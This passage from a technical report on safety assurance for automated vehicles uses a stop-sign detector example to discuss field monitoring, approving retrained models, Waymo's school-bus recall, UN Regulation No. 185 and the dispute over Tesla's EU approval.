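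In 608 simulated scenes, the changing estimate fitted the observed collisions better than any constant rate. It tended to be too high when it exceeded one collision per minute. The scenes averaged 0.83 collisions per minute, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would estimate the rare failures of a car that is ready for the road. The calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it relies on lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres in the added time.

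For the stop-sign car, the method would give 0.0005 failures an hour in ordinary light (10 signs × 1/20,000) and 0.01 in low sun (10 × 1/400 × 0.4). If the team set a single limit of 0.001 an hour, equivalent to missing one sign in 10,000, the software would mark the claim invalid on every sunny evening, even though the safety case allows the car to miss one sign in 1,000 in low sun. People have to choose the limits, decide which threats and barriers belong in the diagram, and check the assumption that the barriers share no common causes of failure, such as a single camera.

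*Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt dissertation, adds the steps before and after this calculation. Its software detects when a design assumption no longer holds, looks for the cause, estimates the risk and chooses an action to reduce it.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the safety argument itself. Its example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and slows down or stops when radiation gets too high. Engineers model the robot in PRISM, a tool that calculates the probability of each outcome. When the specification or the results change, a plugin rewrites the matching part of the safety case. Engineers must still link the results of a second verification tool by hand.

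The researchers have built only this design-time part. In their plan for operation, each claim has a confidence threshold, such as 0.95, and the software reopens the claim if confidence falls below it. After a change to the robot, the software would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to renew first by estimating the resources needed and the importance to safety. Proofs that need few resources could run automatically, while people would review the complex or high-stakes claims. People also have to judge whether the model still describes the real robot. If dirt makes a radiation sensor read low and the model doesn't account for dirt, the software will produce an up-to-date argument that doesn't apply to the real robot.

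Automation can also make the argument worse. Diemert, who has written several safety cases for industry, warns that generating them automatically could undermine the expert thinking that gives them much of their value. Lee and colleagues add that live data can produce more evidence than anyone can process. A sensible division of work is for software to find and reopen the claims that a new result affects, and for a named person to close them.

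### From an event to a revised claim

A car drives through a stop sign without slowing on a wet evening, with no other cars nearby. The car's map shows the sign, but its detector never reported it, so the car saves its video and sensor data. UL 4600 requires the team to link such data to the configuration that produced it, because the cause may exist in only one software version.

The team may have to restrict the cars before it knows the cause. Ratiu and colleagues list options from lowering speeds to excluding certain areas or grounding the fleet, and make the deadline depend on the risk and the number of cars. At one failure per 1,000 low-sun signs, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have about two more failures during a 10-day investigation. A fleet of 100,000 would have about 200, and probably two collisions.

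The team can rarely find the cause from one event, so it looks at other misses in low sun. Of 30 that the monitor did not catch, 16 happened on wet roads, although only a quarter of low-sun approaches were on wet roads. Tests then show that the monitor catches 75% of the detector's misses on dry roads but only 15% on wet ones, where the road reflects the glare from below. The average over all low-sun approaches is still the 60% claimed in the safety case. If the detector misses 1 sign in 400 on both surfaces, the car fails at one low-sun sign in 1,600 on dry roads and one in about 470 on wet ones.

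Every claim in the safety case is true, because the limit of one in 1,000 applied to low sun as a whole. But the requirement was too coarse, because it described glare by the angle of the sun and ignored reflections. The safety engineers decide that the limit must hold separately on wet and dry roads, so the monitor has to catch at least 60% of misses on each.

The data team then collects new data from wet roads in low sun and sets some roads aside for testing. It also searches the old data for wet-road images mislabeled "dry", since those errors may have hidden the problem.

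Finally, the team splits claim G4 in the safety case into two claims, each with its own evidence and indicator. The wet-road claim stays open until a corrected monitor passes its tests and the company approves its release. Until then, the cars slow down whenever the road is wet and the sun is low, whether or not the monitor raises an alarm.

### Where the loop breaks

The investigation worked because the car saved its data even though no alarm had sounded. Suppose the cars uploaded data only when the monitor reported glare. If the detector missed 100 signs and the monitor caught 60 of those misses, the engineers would receive recordings of only those 60. The monitor would appear to catch every miss, and the detector would appear to miss 40% fewer signs than it really does. The engineers would also have almost no evidence of the wet-road problem. The cars therefore also need to save a random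 sample of ordinary approaches.

Near misses are even more likely to go unrecorded. In the running example, 99 of every 100 failures to stop end without a collision. If the company relies on passenger reports, and the share of these failures that passengers report drops from 30% to 15%, the count halves although the cars are no safer. Comparing each car's movements with the map gives a steadier count, except at signs missing from the map. Staff also need to know that nobody will punish them for reporting problems.

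After a breach, the easiest response is to change the threshold. Suppose the team had allowed fewer than 25 low-sun misses a month, and a month ends with 27. If the month was sunny and had 7,500 low-sun signs instead of the usual 6,000, a threshold of about 30 would be fair. If the team raises the threshold because retraining would delay a launch, it is hiding the breach. Stating thresholds per number of signs, as in the table of indicators, already accounts for sunnier months. Someone outside the team should approve any other change. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why a team dismissed a doubt so that reviewers can check its reasoning, and it would be useful to record the reasons for threshold changes too.

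Denney and Pai's taxiing example shows what can happen without such discipline. An operator lets the aircraft stray further before the failover acts, to free the runway sooner. The estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway rises by about half, but its risk category stays the same. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the chance reaches 15 times the approved level, possibly without any accident that would reveal the increase. Denney and Pai keep counting late interventions as failures under the original definition of "late". If the operator had redefined it each time, the indicators would have shown no change.

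Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", indicators about the indicators, to check whether the loop itself is working. One detects a serious failure that no lower-level indicator predicted. Others detect when new breaches arrive before anyone has analysed the previous ones, or when the same breach recurs after a fix. The researchers have not yet tested the idea in practice, but a team could apply these checks to its existing records with little effort.

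The feedback loop can also fail when teams do not share information. Schubert and colleagues found in a German research project that specialists often did not know what information the others needed, so they propose a coordinator who documents each indicator and its source. Chen and colleagues note that ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification for automated driving, treats field monitoring and cybersecurity monitoring as separate parts, while their own framework combines them. If the detector suddenly starts missing the same sign 180 times a day, the safety team may blame a faded sign and ask the council to replace it. The security team may have read an online post about altering signs but not know about the misses. The two teams can keep their own investigators and methods, but they need a shared list of events, with places and times, to recognise when their evidence concerns the same junction.

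## Approving changes to a deployed model

Suppose the team has retrained the stop-sign detector on new images because an indicator showed too many misses in low sun. The new model scores better in the laboratory, and someone has to decide whether to deploy it to 1,000 cars. Retraining is one of several changes that call for such a decision. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also lists recalibrated sensors, updated software libraries, new kinds of user and newly discovered hazards. According to the paper, a claim about a deployed system can stop being valid without any obvious failure.

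### From retraining to release

1. **Describe the change** by comparing the new configuration baseline with the old one. Retraining often brings other changes with it, such as corrected labels or a new confidence threshold. Abeywickrama and colleagues would put the differences in one package with the monitor logs, incident reports and reopened claims.
2. **Find the claims that the change affects.** For the detector, these include its miss rates, the share of misses that the monitor catches, and the claim that cars run the tested software.
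3. **Decide which evidence survives.** The braking tests still apply, but measurements of the old detector do not.
4. **Test for regressions**, meaning signs that the old model found and the new one misses.
5. **Run the new model in shadow mode.** It processes live images and the car records its outputs, but the old model stays in control.
6. **Release the model in stages**, starting with a few cars, with written conditions for stopping.
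7. **Keep a way back** to the old model and its settings.

The second step is hard to get right. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found such impact analyses too pessimistic, so teams repeat work needlessly. Software can help find the affected claims, but *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that one method relies on people to remove false alarms and another, for machine-learning components, works only with a particular safety-case template.

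### Why the old test results do not carry over

Two models with the same design, nearly the same training data and the same average score can still miss different signs. The old results help to bound the new model's miss rate, which cannot be higher than the old miss rate plus the rate of regressions (signs that the old model detected and the new one misses). But to show that regressions affect fewer than one sign in 10,000, the team would need to test 29,956 signs without finding a regression, as many as it would need to test the new model from scratch.

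The old test signs are still useful if they have stayed out of training. They can easily end up there, because developers want to train on the signs that the old model missed.

### Eight fixes and three new misses

The team tests both models on the same 3,000 low-sun signs:

| | New model finds the sign | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model finds the sign** | 2,987 | 3 |
| **Old model misses it** | 8 | 2 |

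The new model halves the number of misses, from 10 to 5. To check whether this could be luck, the team can ignore the 2,989 signs on which the models agree. If the models were equally good, each of the other 11 signs would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The chance of three or fewer heads in 11 tosses is 232/2,048, or about 11%. Doubling this to count equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.23, so a split of eight to three is weak evidence that the new model is better. Even a test twice as large, with a split of 16 to 6, would give a p-value of about 0.05.

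The team should also look at each of the three new misses. Suppose all three are temporary signs at roadworks, and the test contains only 60 such signs. If the misses were unrelated to the type of sign, the chance that all three would be temporary is about 8 in a million. This pattern is hard to dismiss, even though reviewers who look for patterns will sometimes find one by accident. It shows that the new model has trouble with temporary signs, but it is weaker evidence that the old model was better at them, since the old model may have been lucky with these three.

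In the earlier example, a map supplied 99 of every 100 signs that the detector missed, but it did not include temporary signs. If the old model's 10 misses were all permanent signs, the car would fail to stop at 0.1 of them on average. With the new model, it would fail to stop at an average of 0.02 permanent signs and at all three temporary ones. Although the detector misses half as many signs, the car's failures to stop have risen about 30-fold, to just over the limit of one in 1,000. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* is right that a better average should not be enough to release an update. The team should retrain the model with more temporary signs and test it on new ones, or keep the old model.

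### Shadow mode and staged release

A fleet that passes 10,000 stop signs a day, 2% of them in low sun, will pass 3,000 low-sun signs in 15 days. In shadow mode, the cars can save every case in which the two models disagree. If the models disagree as often as they did in the test, people would have to review only about 11 recordings of low-sun signs, plus any false detections made by only one model. The team still needs the map or a random sample of journeys to find signs that both models miss, because the models don't disagree in those cases.

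Shadow mode also cannot show how the car behaves when the new model controls it. This matters more for planning software than for a detector. If a new planner would have braked a second earlier, the sensor data recorded after that point comes from a drive that would have gone differently under the new planner. Simulation or supervised driving has to provide that evidence. A shadow trial in July also provides little evidence of how the model performs in low winter sun.

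The first stages of a release limit the harm a bad model can do, but they detect only large problems. Suppose the new model makes the car fail at one sign in 1,000 overall, ten times the permitted rate. Ten cars together pass about 100 signs a day, so they have a one in four chance of getting through two weeks without a failure. The team can learn more from these cars by measuring the distance at which they confirm each sign, and by choosing cars that often drive through roadworks or into low sun.

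Rolling back to the old model also means restoring its restrictions, such as slowing down whenever the road is wet and the sun is low. The team should rehearse the rollback on a few cars before it needs to do one. If the old model has a security flaw, rolling back may be worse than restricting where the cars drive.

### Repeating only the affected work

Repeating every test after every update could delay improvements that make the car safer. Incremental assurance uses contracts to avoid this repetition. Zheng and colleagues argue that if an updated component still meets its contract, it may need only local re-assurance, with the rest of the safety case left unchanged. For the stop-sign car, the team would retest the updated detector but not the brakes.

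The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) is software that automates part of this work. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) applies it to an automated valet-parking system with a learned object detector. Engineers write each goal in the safety case as a logical rule that names its inputs, its sub-goals and the files it should produce. The lowest-level goals call tools, such as one that searches for dangerous situations in simulation. ETB stores the resulting evidence and tracks which inputs each claim depends on.

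When an input changes, ETB always re-runs the goals that use it directly. It re-runs later goals that depend on them only if their results have changed. In the example, engineers change the system's requirements, so ETB checks the requirements again and translates them into formal specifications. If an engineer has only reworded a requirement and the specifications stay the same, ETB does not need to repeat the tests of the planning software.

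The researchers describe this as preliminary experience. They wrote the rules by hand, covered only fragments of a safety case, and did not assess how likely the search tool was to have missed further failures. Re-running a tool produces current evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether that evidence is good enough.

### When the shortcut fails

Incremental assurance is only as reliable as the team's record of dependencies. Suppose the rule for the monitor's catch rate lists the monitor's software as an input but not the detector. After the detector changes, ETB will keep the 60% figure, even though the team measured it on the old detector's misses.

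The shortcut can also fail when the record is complete:

- **The contract leaves something out.** A limit on the overall miss rate would allow the new model to miss temporary signs more often.
- **Another part is tuned to the old model.** If the monitor raises an alarm when confidence falls below 0.6, and the new model is more confident even when it is wrong, the monitor will rarely react.
- **An output changes its meaning.** The old model might measure the distance to a sign from the camera, and the new one from the front bumper. The format is the same, but the car may now stop about 2 metres too early. Zheng and colleagues warn that changing such a boundary may invalidate several later claims.
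- **Small losses add up.** If the team accepts a miss rate 10% higher than the previous version's in each of five updates, the final rate is 61% higher than the first. Each version therefore has to meet the original limit as well as the comparison with its predecessor.

### Approving each update or a range of updates

UN Regulation No. 156, the companion to the cybersecurity regulation, covers vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's system for managing updates, for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must then identify the target vehicles, confirm that the software suits their configuration, find other systems that depend on the changed one, and record whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority before releasing the update.

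The regulation also requires a vehicle to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. This requirement does not cover a new model that installs correctly but then misses temporary signs, so the manufacturer has to plan for that case itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, the criteria they must meet, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer does not need a new application for a later change that follows the plan, but usually needs one for a change that goes beyond it.

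A similar plan for the stop-sign detector might allow retraining on new low-sun images as long as the camera, the network's design and the ODD stay the same. It could require at most one miss in 400 low-sun signs and set a separate limit for temporary signs. The main advantage is that the team has to choose its pass marks before it sees the results, when nobody is under pressure to save a particular release. The main weakness is that the plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. Regulation 156 covers any kind of update, but it mostly governs how the manufacturer makes the decision and sets no limit on missed signs. A carmaker could combine the two approaches by writing such a plan for routine retraining and doing a full impact analysis for every other change.

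### Waymo's release guidelines and the school buses

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's guidelines for approving the deployment of an automated driving system. Waymo (2025) summarises them as twelve criteria, each with a distinct role in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptably low, and adds that the industry has no consensus on how to judge this. Having several criteria is useful if a release must satisfy each one, because a low crash rate then cannot make up for breaking a traffic law. Favaro (2026), in the journal version, cautions that the criteria also depend on good safety management.

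Three months after publishing the guidelines, Waymo produced a release that made some cars drive past stopped school buses. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

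The feature that moved the car had not changed, so a test of the prediction software alone could have shown an improvement and missed the problem. The timing may also have hidden the problem, because cars in a trial during the summer holidays would have encountered few school buses.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release reached most of the fleet. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

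By then the regulator was investigating too. NHTSA had opened the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after media reports of an incident in Atlanta. In Texas, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office (Topka, 2025), refers to 19 violations there. Five of them came after Waymo said it had issued updates, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix, so it is important to know which software version each one was running.

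Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the company's reply that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. That is good evidence about overall safety, but it does not show that the cars would now wait for a school bus.

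### After the fix

The violations continued. In December, when every car already had the fix, Waymo collected data on the Austin district's buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognise the buses' signals (The Texas Tribune, 2026). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

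One of these had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that on 12 January the car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The fix for the August fault could have worked perfectly without preventing this. The safety claim that matters is that the car stays still until the bus has finished loading or unloading, whatever might make it move, including a remote assistant's answer.

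In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. A Bot Mutiny blog post, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

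Neither statement shows whether the cars improved. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between the end of the repair and the new inquiry. If the cars drove the same amount each week and nothing had improved, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the repair. If the real share was 60%, the weekly rate fell by more than half, but incidents continued. Waymo's period without citations includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

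To measure the improvement, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. NHTSA had asked for this number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the software version in each incident, every related design change and the role of remote assistance. If the faulty software passed one stopped bus in 200, Waymo would need about 600 independent encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the new version was better, and about 6,000 to show that it was ten times better. Replaying the old incidents in simulation would show only that the new version does not repeat them.

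While a company gathers such evidence, it can limit where or when its cars drive. According to letters from NHTSA, Waymo did this in two later recalls. It tightened its weather limits after cars drove into standing water, and restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. If Waymo had paused driverless service during school-bus hours, it would have lost its morning and afternoon trips in Austin, but it could have counted encounters with school buses while human safety drivers were on board and resumed driverless service once the count was high enough.

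## Assessing the result against standards and regulations

An assessor who did not build the stop-sign car has to accept or reject the evidence for it. The assessor may be a government authority, a customer or a safety board inside the company, and first needs to know which standards and laws apply and what each one leaves out.

### What the standards cover

The table compares the main frameworks with the five disciplines. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, contains EASA's draft rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint draft standard from EUROCAE and SAE for machine learning in aircraft.

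| Framework | Safety engineering | Reliability analysis | Data and model control | Cybersecurity | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Require | Require | Require | Mostly omit | Require in the field, recommend on board |
| UL 4600 | Requires | Requires | Requires | Requires, but takes methods from elsewhere | Requires |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends | Mostly omits | Recommends |
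| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Would require | Would require | Would require | Would require | Would require in service |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Relies on other aviation standards | Would require for the model | Would require | Relies on other aviation standards | Covers in part |

None of these frameworks is legally binding by itself, but contracts often require compliance with them, and courts may use them to judge whether a company took enough care.

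| Framework | Legal force | Latest milestone |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | December 2018 (second edition), June 2022 and December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Third edition, March 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None, as it contains only guidance | January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | Voluntary once published | Still a draft at the end of 2025 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | None until EASA adopts it | Published November 2025, open for comment until February 2026 |
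| ED-324/ARP6983 | Voluntary, but authorities could accept it as a way to show compliance | Still a draft at the end of 2025 |

A contract should name the exact edition, because a supplier that promises to follow "TS 22440" could mean any of several drafts.

UL 4600 requires a team to address a long list of topics, but neither it nor the ISO standards set a limit on how many stop signs a car may miss. A company could comply with all three ISO standards and still have no analysis of altered signs. The assessor should therefore ask which standard the team used for each discipline, and who filled the gaps the standards leave.

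### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, governments adopted the first global rules on fully automated driving in separate votes under two treaties (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The 1958 treaty lets a manufacturer sell a car approved in one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition. The rules do not cover assisted driving.

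After the vote, parties to the 1958 agreement can still block their version, Regulation No. 185. According to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections. Otherwise it should take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it yet. Under the 1998 agreement, each government decides how much to put into national law and can decline in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

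Most vehicle rules set a test and a pass mark. This regulation relies more on the company's processes, its safety case and monitoring in service, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that collects UN vehicle papers. For the stop-sign car, approval would involve four main steps:

1. **Audit.** The authority audits the company's safety management system. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* has it check that the safety policy covers objectives, responsibilities and safety culture.
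2. **Safety case.** The manufacturer argues that the car can do the whole driving task safely. Proposed wording for the guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, makes clear that its examples are not compulsory and that authorities must assess each case on its own merits.
3. **Tests.** The manufacturer tests the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. As UN News reports, its simulation tools have to meet strict credibility criteria.
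4. **Monitoring.** After approval, the manufacturer monitors the cars and reports to the authority, and the cars store safety-relevant data.

The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this benchmark and does not presume that any method is better than another. The method they choose can change the detector's target. For example, if careful drivers cause half as many injuries per hour as average drivers, a team that had started from the average would have to halve its injury budget. The car could then fail to stop at no more than one sign in two million, instead of one in a million.

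Another draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers what happens if the car fails one of the assessor's tests. The manufacturer repeats the test and develops a remedy if the result is the same. If the result differs, the manufacturer and the assessor discuss the difference and agree on what to do next.

A successful repeat test should not cancel an earlier failure. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car fails at only one sign in 10,000, but the assessor sees one failure in 20 approaches. The manufacturer then completes another 20 without any. If the claimed rate were correct, the chance of at least one failure would be 0.2% in 20 approaches and still only 0.4% in all 40, so the claim remains doubtful.

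A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some of the regulation's requirements have no instructions for assessing them, and that some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. Two authorities could therefore approve the same car after checking different things. In November a UN working party submitted a full guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes as an attempt to harmonise how authorities apply the rules.

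Other papers from October show what the first version leaves unsettled:

- Britain suggests considering new requirements for remote assistance. In January a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus, so this is a real gap.
- Japan wants to examine whether end-to-end driving systems need their own requirements, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.
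- The Netherlands proposes auditing how companies manage AI, which could avoid re-approval of model updates. A good process could still have produced the retrained detector that missed temporary signs, so each release would also need pass marks.
- The European Commission tested possible safety performance indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Its best result means that the distance to the vehicle ahead could distinguish a crash from normal driving about 88% of the time.

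### How other rules compare

| Rules | Who decides before release | Main evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An approval authority | Management system, safety case, tests and monitoring | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An approval authority | Management system, safety concept, traffic scenarios, tests and reports from use | In force |
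| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government | Evidence judged against a Statement of Safety Principles | Statement still a draft |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer | Self-certification, then crash reports | Voluntary guidance in preparation |

The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), last consolidated in March 2026. The regulation sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must use. This makes cars easier to compare than under the UN approach, but a fixed list of scenarios might omit some conditions, such as low sun on a wet road. To clarify the regulation, the European Commission (2025) published an interpretation and two addenda, the second of which covers the ODD and the tests that authorities run themselves.

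Britain's 2024 Act uses nearly the same benchmark as the UN. It requires a statement of principles, which must aim for automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The second aim matters if automated cars are safe individually but add a lot of traffic. The statement sets out principles for judging a car, so it cannot replace a numerical limit for the detector.

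In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority has to approve an automated car before release. Federal rulemaking in 2026 has mostly aimed to reduce requirements. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, describes a January request for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. NHTSA also asked to renew a less demanding version of its crash-reporting rules. In July it opened a comment period, running until July 2027, for new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. For now, the main federal checks are investigations and recalls after release, like those of Waymo.

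The EU's AI Act has little immediate effect on cars or aircraft, because its requirements for high-risk AI apply to them only through vehicle and aviation law. EASA's proposal is one step towards bringing those requirements into aviation law. For products that the Act covers directly, such as many medical devices, the requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028.

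### What an independent assessor does

Assessors cannot recheck everything, so they take samples. They might trace one hazard, such as entering a junction without stopping, through the tolerable failure rate, the detector's limit, the test signs, their labels and the software in the car. At each step they should check the original record, because a summary can hide a looser limit, as in the SMIRK safety case.

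If one chain in 10 has a broken link, a random sample of 20 chains has an 88% chance of including a broken one. If only one in 100 is broken, the chance falls to 18%. Random samples are therefore good for judging whether a team generally works carefully, but the assessor also has to pick the most dangerous chains deliberately.

The assessor then repeats a test, preferably on the car's own computer. If they replay 300 randomly chosen recordings and get the reported detections every time, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the reported results would differ. The replay can't reveal wrong labels, because both runs use the same ones. It also helps to test the system on new signs, such as temporary ones photographed in low sun.

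The assessor next looks for interfaces that no team is responsible for. For example, the assessor can ask two teams separately who deals with an altered stop sign. If each team names the other, neither is dealing with it. Using suppliers creates more of these interfaces. One British paper on the UN regulation considers approving a driving system separately from the car. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every model, but the paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

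Finally, the assessors' independence and competence need checking. Nobody who helped to design the monitor, or whose next contract depends on a favourable result, should assess it. No single assessor is likely to be competent in every discipline, so an assessment team should record who judged which part and have one member review all the parts together.

Some questions quickly expose gaps:

- Which software version produced this result, and is it the one in the car?
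- What is the failure rate in the worst permitted conditions, and how many independent tests support it?
- How many of the detector's actual misses did the monitor catch?
- When would the fallback itself be dangerous, and can the car tell?
- Which doubts are still open, and who accepted them?
- What observation would make you take the cars off the road, and who can order it?

A team that needs a week to answer the first question probably has poor control of its versions. If nobody can answer the last question, the assessor should not approve the car, however good its test results are.

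### The dispute over Tesla's supervised driving system

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system that Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. A human driver must supervise it, so Regulation No. 185 does not apply. The UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver and describe overreliance on the system as a potential safety risk.

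EU law allows one country to provisionally approve a new technology that existing rules do not fully cover. Other countries may accept that approval, and a committee of member states votes on extending it to the whole EU. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, counted 12 of the 27 countries as supporting Tesla's system in late November. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

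RDW says the system is safe but will not publish its reasons. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, report that the authority cited Tesla's commercial secrets as grounds for withholding them. RDW told them that it had not relied on Tesla's own safety statistics and had done "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads. It did not say how it had measured safety.

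Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents about the review secret, according to emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request. It also gave several European regulators American safety data that Reuters described as inflated. Companies have a fair argument for some secrecy, because they may reveal more to an authority if competitors cannot read it. But legal experts told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much.

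In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, also objects to the procedure, saying that a closed committee could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads on the basis of one national approval. But Germany's transport minister supports fast approval across the EU, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026).

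In November RDW approved changes to the system that Tesla had requested, including a lower cap on speeding. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the software may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%.

On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the old cap allowed 75 km/h. With the delay and gentle braking assumed for the stop-sign car, stopping from that speed takes about 83 metres, which is more than the 80 metres within which Hawkins's detector has to find signs. Stopping from 55 km/h takes about 47 metres. Without seeing RDW's review, outsiders cannot tell whether RDW had considered the higher speeds acceptable, or why it changed its position.

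*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants further safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval. The committee discussed Tesla's assisted-driving system at two meetings without voting. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee's draft agenda for that date mentions a possible vote for the first time. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, also describes a vote on that date as only possible. *Tesla FSD* (Matta, 2026) says Elon Musk still hopes for approval in December.

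RDW's tests cannot have shown how often the system leads to serious crashes. Waymo's comparison implies that human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 4.4 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a system does no worse would take about 13 million miles without such a crash. An authority can realistically test only particular behaviours, so its conclusion depends on which ones it chooses.

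Without revealing Tesla's code or training data, RDW could publish the distance driven, the conditions, the pass marks, the failures and how it measured drivers' attention. National experts may see more than the public does. But a country that cannot see at least this much has little basis for voting yes, because it has only another authority's conclusion.

### Settling uncertainty on public roads

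In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that approval under EU Regulation 2022/1426 does not resolve the uncertainty about automated cars, even when the process works as intended. Authorities cannot fully inspect such a car or verify in a laboratory how it will behave on real roads. He finds that the regulation therefore limits the operational design domain, requires tests of the whole car's behaviour instead of how its components work, and relies more on road tests and surveillance after sale. This removes the boundary between testing and deployment. In his view, the public have become subjects in an experiment that keeps being extended.

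Supporters of the new UN rules describe them in similar terms, but approvingly. The University of Warwick's *Global rules for automated vehicles announced* quotes researchers who call continuous learning from deployments one of the regulation's key features.

The best reply to Eriksson is that nobody can drive 13 million representative miles in a laboratory, and that waiting would prolong avoidable harm if automated cars turn out to be safer. Staged deployment limits the harm while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a new system has 10 times the human rate of serious crashes, or one every 440,000 miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. A fleet of 10,000 cars would have more than two serious crashes a day. A first stage of 100 cars would have one about every 44 days, and the company could stop after the first crash.

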